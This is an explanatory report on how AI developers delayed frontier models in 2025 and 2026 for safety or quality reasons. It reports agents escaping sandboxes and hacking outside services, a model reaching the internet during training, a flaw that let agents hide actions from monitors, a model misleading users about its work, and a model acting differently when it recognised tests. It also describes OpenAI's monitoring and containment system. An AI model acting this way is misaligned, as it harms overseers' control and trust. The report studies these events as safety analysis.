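# Delaying frontier AI models to invest in research: when it is justified and how markets react

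## What a developer can delay

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the gap between American developers is usually no more than a few months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Even so, a developer sometimes decides to start, continue or release a model later than it could have, a decision called a deferral. The developer may think the model is dangerous, find it disappointing, or want to use its engineers and chips for something else first.

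A model has at least six dates, and moving one can leave the others almost unchanged. People usually talk about "delaying a model" as if it had only one date.

### From pretraining to general release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer runs very large amounts of data, mostly text and code, through a neural network, and a training program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it outputs) until the network predicts the data well. This can occupy a large computing cluster for months. The resulting base model has learned a lot from the data but makes a poor assistant. A developer can build several finished models from the same base model.

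In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other software tools, so the model is already acting on computer systems long before customers use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts frontier reinforcement learning runs among the company's highest-risk work for this reason.

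Testing overlaps with training. Developers run benchmarks, ask experts to attack the model, and set traps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such trap for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, released in September 2026. Testers took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and watched whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Developers can also pause work on a model because of test results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, early evaluations left the company unable to rule out that Astra could break into well-protected systems without human help. The company then paused those internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security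 controls.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, including research, before or without public release. Outsiders give this stage little attention, but it matters a great deal because the work includes building the next model. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. WPXI reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI.

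Developers also usually release models in steps. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to "a limited set of organizations" and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). It also staged the release by ability, planning to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and later to a wider programme for people who defend computer systems.

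Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion weights. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August, watched for misuse in between, and published the full model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not take back weights that people had already downloaded, but releasing smaller versions first gave it some control over the process. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can instead give access to some customers before others, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong.

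### What each stop leaves running

A developer can finish a model and delay only its release. Its staff can still use the model, so research continues and the loss is mostly commercial. Anthropic did this with the first Claude. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company had finished training the chatbot by the summer of 2022 and chose to continue internal safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and took the market's attention. In 2026 Anthropic also held back Mythos, a model whose hacking ability worried the company. Amodei later said that Anthropic had held it from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the newsletter Tech Trenches.

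Delaying a release protects the public from misuse by customers but does much less about what a model might do inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The break-in began in a test, so a later release date would not have prevented it.

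A limit on internal deployment, by contrast, slows research because the developer's own engineers lose their best tool, but customers may notice nothing. A narrower version is the waiting period, a fixed time after training during which the developer may not use a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has begun a trial of a 14-day waiting period, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Engineers can still use the new model for safety and security work during the waiting period.

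Pausing reinforcement learning leaves a model partly trained, but the base model keeps its value and the developer can resume where it stopped. The developer can also easily pause some runs and continue others. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI had finished a two-week pause on its latest models. It was still holding its largest planned run but continuing smaller ones. Other research and work on customer products also continued, Fortune reported.

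Delaying pretraining takes the longest to affect customers. Existing models stay on sale, and the developer can still release models that are further along. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the month in which pretraining of their successor had been due to start. Customers notice the delay only when the next generation is late, and it may be late by less than the length of the pretraining delay because smaller experiments can continue in the meantime. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei expects these experiments to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

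A delay to pretraining is also the hardest kind for outsiders to verify. Users can see whether a product has been released, but only the developer knows when it planned to start a training run. Tech Trenches reasonably complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date.

### The headlines of 30 November 2026

On that day Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development, and much of the press misdescribed what Anthropic had put off. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported, despite its headline, that the company had pushed back the model's training by at least six weeks. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) also referred to the release in its title. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) went further, and its headline said the new Claude would now come out in January.

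Pretraining may begin in January. Reinforcement learning, testing and internal deployment all come after that, and Anthropic has given no launch date. A customer who planned around the Greek headline would be waiting for a product that did not yet exist.

The word "release" did have some basis, though, because Amodei disclosed in the same essay that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited the full internal deployment of one model pending more tests. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, distinguished the release pause from the pretraining delay, and UNN listed all three measures. The three deferrals came at different stages and differed in length and effect, but several headlines treated them as one. The distinction matters because a pause in releases soon reduces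 sales without affecting research, while a delay to pretraining has little effect at first but sets back the whole next generation of models.

### Three uses for the time

A delay can free research capacity, meaning the researchers, engineers, computing power and secure infrastructure that a developer can use for work on new models or on safety. The delay achieves nothing by itself unless the developer uses this capacity, which it can do in three broad ways.

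A developer can delay a model to try to make it more capable. In June 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI’s open model is delayed*). In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

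A developer can spend the time gained by a delay on safety and security. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, and then began moving more than 100 others, from teams that build and run its models to alignment (making models behave as intended), security and monitoring. It also began reviewing its reinforcement learning tasks and its pretraining data, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The stage at which a developer delays matters because it can add a monitoring system at almost any point, but problems in the pretraining data are easier to fix before pretraining starts. Afterwards, the developer would have to train the model again or try to correct it in later stages.

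The third use is serving customers, and much of the hardware that does this could run experiments instead. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had left it needing to keep capacity for existing ones, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI did not delay a model in that case, but a developer short of chips could relieve the same pressure by releasing its next model later. None of the developers in the table below gave this as a reason. It may never have been one, or developers may have thought that citing caution would sound better than admitting to a chip shortage.

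These uses overlap, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and also sells better. In internal tests, for example, OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued with risky steps without asking, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. These safety failings are also defects that would annoy any paying customer. OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base, so most of the pretraining work survives. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reported that the company offered no new launch date. A developer's stated reason for a delay is therefore weak evidence of how it spends the time. Its allocation of staff and computing power is better evidence, when the developer discloses it.

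### Deferrals from 2019 to 2026

Until mid-2026, every case in this table involved a developer holding back a release. After that, developers also began to halt training and internal use.

| When | Developer | What stopped | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | OpenAI | Release of the full GPT-2 | Fake news, spam, impersonation | OpenAI |
| From summer 2022, over three months | Anthropic | Release of the first Claude | More safety testing | TIME |
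| From spring 2025 | Meta | Release of Llama 4 Behemoth | Too little improvement | Wall Street Journal |
| June 2025 to later that summer | OpenAI | Release of an open-weight model | Unexpected research advance | Zeff |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Hacking ability | Tech Trenches |
| Two weeks, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on latest models | Securing research systems | OpenAI |
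| From 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra work below new security standard | Possible critical hacking ability | OpenAI |
| Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI | Largest reinforcement learning run | Higher safety bar for training | OpenAI |
| From September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of most powerful models | Agent evaded internet limits | Digital Trends |
| Due October 2026, cancelled | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety and alignment standards | Mediafax |
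| November 2026 to January 2027 or later | Anthropic | Pretraining of next model | Weight security and alignment | Rojas |
| Disclosed November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers needed work | Rojas |
| Disclosed November 2026 | Anthropic | Full internal deployment of one model | More testing | Rojas |
| 14 days per model, from November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of new models to build successors | Slowing AI-driven self-improvement | UNN |

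Anyone who has to judge a deferral, whether one of these or the next, needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which stage stopped, what kept running, and did the developer stop because the model was unsafe or because it was not good enough?
2. What can the developer do with the extra time that it could not have done anyway?
3. What does the wait cost, and under what conditions does it pay for itself?
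4. Will open-weight models from rivals supply the same capability in the meantime?
5. Who has the power to wait, and what holds them to it once waiting becomes expensive?
6. How did the share price move, and how much of that move had anything to do with the deferral?
7. Which of the critics' objections survive a look at the facts?

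## Delays for safety: what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The safety argument for deferring a model is that its abilities have grown faster than the developer's means of controlling it and keeping customers from misusing it, so the developer should hold it back while improving those means. In August 2026, Sam Altman said that progress had accelerated and that OpenAI had committed to step in when its models' capabilities began to outpace its ability to make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Three months later, Dario Amodei made nearly the same case for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) ruled out a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but wrote that developers had to slow down enough to steer.

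To close the gap, the safeguards have to improve more than the models do during the delay. A company that halts one training run while its models improve by other routes could end the delay as far behind as it started. The company also needs some idea of how good the safeguards must be before it resumes. Otherwise, neither the company nor outsiders can know when the work is finished.

### OpenAI's summer halt

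OpenAI's pauses followed a run of incidents in which AI agents, its own and other developers', escaped their test environments and sometimes entered real organisations' systems. Immediately after the July incident, the company stopped all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had restored a narrower, more secure way of executing code fairly quickly, and that staff had then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which covered the latest models meant for release, took place in the same period, but its exact dates are unclear. According to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which drew on the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun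 or when it expected to return to its normal pace. Mia Glaese, a head of safety at the company, said that things were very far from back to normal.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra in early August gave OpenAI a separate reason for caution. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, ties the safeguards a model needs to what the model can do. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached "High", one level down. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" for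 Astra, and it announced this the next day.

OpenAI used an unusual standard of proof when it paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls. It acted because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, and it confirmed the danger about three and a half weeks later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the answers might have leaked into its training data. Staff therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first "Critical" model.

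OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. That is probably true of slowing development, but Anthropic had already held back the release of Mythos for the same reason.

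The hold on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run mainly delayed Astra's successors, because the larger runs that OpenAI held longest were for *future* versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, even though it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. Perhaps the new secure environments had limited room at first, and the most important run took priority. OpenAI said that it was moving safety and alignment work into those environments before everything else, and on 18 August a significant number of other Astra jobs were still waiting.

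### What OpenAI built in that time

Much of the work was containment. OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes (sealed-off environments) for any job that runs model-written code, and it cut riskier jobs off from the internet so that compromising one service should not be enough to reach it. It also removed shared services that an agent might exploit and reduced standing privileges on its systems.

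The monitoring changed more. Before the summer, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not monitored all other runs in which models used tools. Under the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

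OpenAI put the computing overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model as opposed to adjusting its weights. The overhead is a smaller share of a whole training run, and of the company's total computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a reinforcement learning run spends 70% of its computing on generating the model's attempts at tasks and the rest on adjusting weights. Monitoring would then add 14% to the computing the run needs, and on a fixed cluster the company would get about 12% less training done in the same time. The overhead varies a lot between jobs, according to OpenAI. It also continues for as long as the company keeps monitoring, so over a year it could easily set training back more than the two-week halt did.

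OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better. When it tried jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its restrictions) on both models, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share getting through on that test set fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, and OpenAI has separate classifiers behind the model to catch some of the rest. OpenAI attributed Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining, and pretraining ended well before August. Most of the credit for the isolation and monitoring can go to the pause, but the better behaviour probably came in large part from work that OpenAI would have done anyway.

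### Eleven days in September

On 20 September a research model got limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to halt all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The company's safety case for the work, a reasoned argument that the risk was acceptable, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had turned out to be false.

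The second held up only partly. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that monitoring detected the behaviour in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The detection time was well within the target OpenAI had set in August for raising an alert, but the response time was well over the target for acting on one, if this alert ranked as a likely breach of a critical boundary. OpenAI acknowledged that its automatic shutdown had failed.

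OpenAI also abandoned the model involved. It was more cautious than it had to be, since the training run's scoring had correctly penalised the behaviour and more training would arguably have removed it.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found several ways out through unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI used and mistakes in the set-up of its services, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems they found. It also moved all reinforcement learning of frontier models onto a stored copy of the web, so that models can practise searching without accessing real sites. Customers' products kept their internet access.

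Some of this helped people outside OpenAI. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February without knowing that it was a security hole, but they did not release a new version until after OpenAI told them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

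Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's count of 11 days starts on 20 September, when it stopped the first run. The wider halt began later, so it must have been somewhat shorter.

### The model OpenAI did not release

During the pause, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement to the Associated Press (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less honest and worse at respecting users' limits, but it was also less prone to giving up on tasks early, which OpenAI calls model laziness.

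The improvement and the regression may have a common cause. A model that learns to push through obstacles may also push through those put there on purpose, such as a permission it lacks. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the balance was hard to find. If the two do share a cause, this gap differs from the one in August, when OpenAI could put up a stronger sandbox in a few weeks because engineers know how to build one. This time OpenAI first had to find out what had gone wrong, and part of the regression might be inseparable from the improvement.

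On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. By the end of the month, the next version was less aligned. A developer therefore cannot assume that alignment gains in one model will carry over to the next, even when the version number rises by only 0.1.

### Selected users first: Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can release a model to some users before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme in which they could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Amodei wrote in June that this model was perhaps the most emblematic evidence of what frontier models could do to banks, infrastructure and national security. Anthropic released a model of the same class to general customers that month. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos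 5* (June 2026), described safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The reasoning is that attackers and defenders want the same ability, and whoever gets it first has an advantage. If a bank's engineers have the model two months before criminals do, they can patch the flaws it finds. The size of the advantage in this case is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders benefit most from finding flaws. Exploiting flaws also helps them decide which to fix first, but it is more obviously useful to attackers, which strengthens the case for keeping the model from the general public.

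This middle course has since become common. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that by August both companies were releasing models to selected partners first. OpenAI did the same with Astra's advanced hacking abilities. Limiting release in this way keeps some revenue coming in and lets people with real systems to protect test the model. But it depends on the developer choosing its users well and offers little protection against escapes during training or testing.

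### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

In August, Anthropic maintained that it needed no pause like OpenAI's because its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one, Axios reported. It had changed course by 26 October, when it disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to Tech Trenches. On 30 November, the public learned that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that alignment was a second purpose. Amodei said that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the decision.

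So this was a precaution against theft of the weights, and such a precaution makes most sense before pretraining. Once the weights exist, anyone who steals them can keep the model permanently and run it without Anthropic's monitoring, even if Anthropic later improves its security.

Anthropic built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This precaution seems reasonable because OpenAI's agents had just found unknown flaws in open-source components that OpenAI depended on. However, in-house replacements will have bugs too, and fewer outsiders will be looking for them.

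Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nobody outside the company knows how many were serious or how many remain. Amodei said the scale was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If so, other developers presumably have a similar backlog, and attackers with a good model could search for it too.

The staff moves are easier to interpret. The second group, of more than 100 people, includes some of the senior leaders of technical teams. People who would have run the next pretraining cannot do so while they are hardening a cluster, so the reassignments took effort away from pretraining, whatever Anthropic's original schedule was. On alignment, besides the review of training tasks and data, Anthropic now assesses significant new training methods before adopting them, both for safety and for monitorability, meaning whether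 people can still follow what the resulting model is doing.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier of capability, and safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared a model for internal use. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the period, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommends for legislation. How much the period restricts Anthropic also depends on how the company distinguishes exempt work from research meant to make future models more capable, and the two are hard to separate. For example, better automated monitoring of coding agents makes them safer and also lets a company leave them working for longer.

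Much work continued. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and released its 5.2 models in November.

### Was there a bar to clear?

OpenAI had published a fairly exact threshold for stopping, but its threshold for starting again was much vaguer. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place", and released Astra because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A reader can check whether a requirement exists but not whether it is strict enough. OpenAI was clearer about the September pause. During the pause, it said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system with further attacks, and it has since made continuous security testing one of its criteria for authorising new training. For GPT-6.1, it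 referred to a bar but gave no figure.

Anthropic used to have a firmer rule than either company has now. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy required it to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company replaced this rule with a more flexible approach in February 2026. No published rule therefore required the November postponement or determines when it must end. Amodei wrote that the company will wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also did not say what standard the misuse classifiers had missed when Anthropic paused its general releases.

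Vague targets are much easier to defend for alignment than for security. There is no agreed measure of alignment, and a company that commits to a test score in advance gives its staff a reason to train for that score. For security, a company could set a specific target, such as "an outside team with insider access fails to extract dummy weights in a month".

Anthropic has written targets like that. In February it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers by 1 January 2027. The method had to match everything the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty could find (a bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic assessed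 its own result, but outsiders can at least see the target and the deadline. A few similar lines about January would have made the postponement much easier to judge.

### Did the work fit the gap?

As far as anyone can tell from what they have disclosed, both companies largely used their pauses to work on the problems that had prompted them. OpenAI rebuilt the environments its models had escaped, and Anthropic, which was worried about theft, built clusters that are harder to steal from.

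The work OpenAI did during its summer pause was not enough. The September incident came only 23 days after it restarted the big run. OpenAI had spent much of the summer on network isolation and had decided that its requirements were in place, but there was still a gap in that area. When it told its agents to look for more holes, they found some within days. The most favorable reading is that the August monitoring caught in minutes what might otherwise have gone unnoticed, which is valuable. Still, the episode suggests that OpenAI restarted when it had finished the work on its list, and that the list was too short. It would be better to attack the finished system and restart only when the attacks fail, which is close to what OpenAI did in September.

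Even then, OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that take some effort, and the company accepts that future models may discover weaknesses it does not know about.

Anthropic has not yet reached its restart date, so it is too early to apply the same test to it. Its security work is concrete, but its alignment work is harder to assess because the results will show up only in a model that Anthropic has not begun to train.

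### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little about these delays at the time. OpenAI disclosed its September pause within about a week, but it resumed frontier training on 1 October and did not announce this until 23 October. Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed its postponement.

Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, and both companies have started to use them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published in October, The Straits Times reported, and someone judging a restart needs that verification.

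Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and promised them the same kind of access as employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but doubts that developers are keeping it in full, because they also have trade secrets to protect (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Evaluators could settle most of the open questions about January if they can see the restricted clusters and the calendar, but if the restrictions keep them out of the clusters, the security work will have made the delay harder to check.

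The prospectus supports the claim that Anthropic delayed pretraining. Even Tech Trenches, which is scornful about the postponement in general, accepts that something in the schedule really changed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The prospectus doesn't show whether the safeguards will be good enough when pretraining begins, and for now Anthropic is the only judge of that. Jackson (2026) made the same complaint about OpenAI in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, arguing that the decision was probably right but that a private company should not have been the one to make it.

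## Delays for quality: Meta's spending and its late models

Meta has delayed models mainly because they were not good enough. The commercial argument for fixing or rebuilding a weak model before releasing it is that customers can switch between AI models fairly easily, so a model that is worse than its rivals and no cheaper earns little. A bad release also harms the developer's reputation, and people may distrust its next model.

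Rivals keep improving while a company delays its model. A weaker model can also sell well if it is cheap or comes inside a product people already use.

### Llama 4 and the rebuild

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and critics widely dismissed them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta had raised its published test scores by using specialised versions it never released. The downloadable version did worse, and Meta later admitted what it had done. A Meta executive denied a more serious accusation, that the company had trained its models on the test questions (Fortune, 2026). The affair still hurt Meta's reputation a year later, when the company published scores for its next model and Kahn recalled the episode, warning that independent experts still had to confirm the new results.

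Delaying a model does little to improve it if nobody knows how to fix it. The delayed Behemoth did not help Meta recover, and the company released no new model for a year after Llama 4.

Meta started again with new people. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Japan Today's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026), Zuckerberg recruited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often in person. Kahn reports that pay offers to researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

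ARY News' *Meta targets 2026 launch for new image and video AI models* (2025) reported in December that several of the recruits had already left and that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was leaving to start a company. The group building the new models disagreed with senior executives about priorities and how to make money from the models, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Delays Avocado AI Model Launch to May Amid Performance Lag*.

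Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the company spent nine months rebuilding its whole system for developing models. Meta planned to check that the new methods worked on a small model before training larger ones. This is a sensible use of a delay, because a mistake in a small model costs much less than the same mistake in a model the size of Behemoth.

### Avocado

The first important product of the rebuild was a model known internally as Avocado. In December 2025 Meta planned to release it in the first half of 2026, and later aimed for March. On 12 March the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed the release until at least May. Internal tests had shown Avocado behind the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny* (2026). It was better than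 Meta's earlier models and some older rivals, but did not match Google's newest Gemini models.

Megan Fu, a Meta product manager, wrote in an internal memo that Avocado was the company's most capable base model so far and suggested that it could overtake rivals after more post-training (the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning). Executives also discussed licensing Gemini for some Meta products until Avocado was ready. Licensing would have been embarrassing for a company that had promoted its own models for years, but it would have made the delay much less harmful, since the products could have improved without Avocado.

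On 8 April Meta released Muse Spark, which was probably Avocado under its public name. Meta had planned a larger follow-up to Avocado called Watermelon, which Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race* identifies as Muse Wonder, the model Meta released in October. If Muse Spark was Avocado, the delay lasted only a few weeks, much less than the press had reported.

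Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines the results of many tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 when it came out.

Muse Spark had nearly caught up in reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Meta reported 89.5%, against 92.7% to 94.3% for the three leaders. On a difficult set of health questions, it was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 and far ahead of the other two. It was still weak at programming. *Life After Llama* gives its score on Artificial Analysis's coding index as 47, against 57 for GPT-5.4. On a test of office tasks that models complete unaided, it beat Gemini but was well behind GPT-5.4. Meta acknowledged weaknesses in coding and long tasks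 but released the model anyway. Meta never published its March scores, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the extra weeks helped.

Safety concerns do not seem to have affected the release date. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This makes test results less reliable, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Meta found early signs of such a change in behaviour in a small subset of alignment tests but decided not to hold back the release because of them.

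### Catching up after the release

Meta released three updates to Muse Spark between July and early September. Artificial Analysis has revised its index several times, so scores from different months are often not comparable, but its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) puts all three updates and their main rivals on one scale. For each update, the table compares the version available to customers with the highest-scoring rival at the time.

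| Release | Meta's score | Best rival | Rival's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | 53 | Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | 57 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 5 |

Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, followed in mid-October. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives scores on a newer version of the index, where most scores are lower. Muse Wonder Full ranked second in the world with 56 points, two behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, the leader in September. Muse Wonder scored 52.

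Muse Wonder Full did not hold that position for long. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 28 October that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place, and on 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second. This left Meta's model behind models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the same three companies that had been ahead of Muse Spark in April.

### What Zuckerberg said in July

On 2 July Zuckerberg told employees that some of Meta's bets had not paid off yet. Aaj News' *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), a Reuters report based on a recording, shows that he was talking mostly about a reorganisation, rather than Meta's models or all its AI spending. In May Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 employees to AI teams. When executives planned this in January and February, they were very optimistic about agents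 such as Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, and worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. Zuckerberg said in July that agents had not "really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least four months.

Zuckerberg also forecast that Meta would see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, which outsiders can partly check. On 29 July he was already more positive, saying in the second-quarter results that "the results are already showing" (Meta (2026)). He gave analysts the examples of better advertising and content recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *Meta shares tumble as Mark Zuckerberg tries to sell his vision* (2026). These examples are consistent with what he had told employees, because AI can improve advertising even while agents fall short of expectations.

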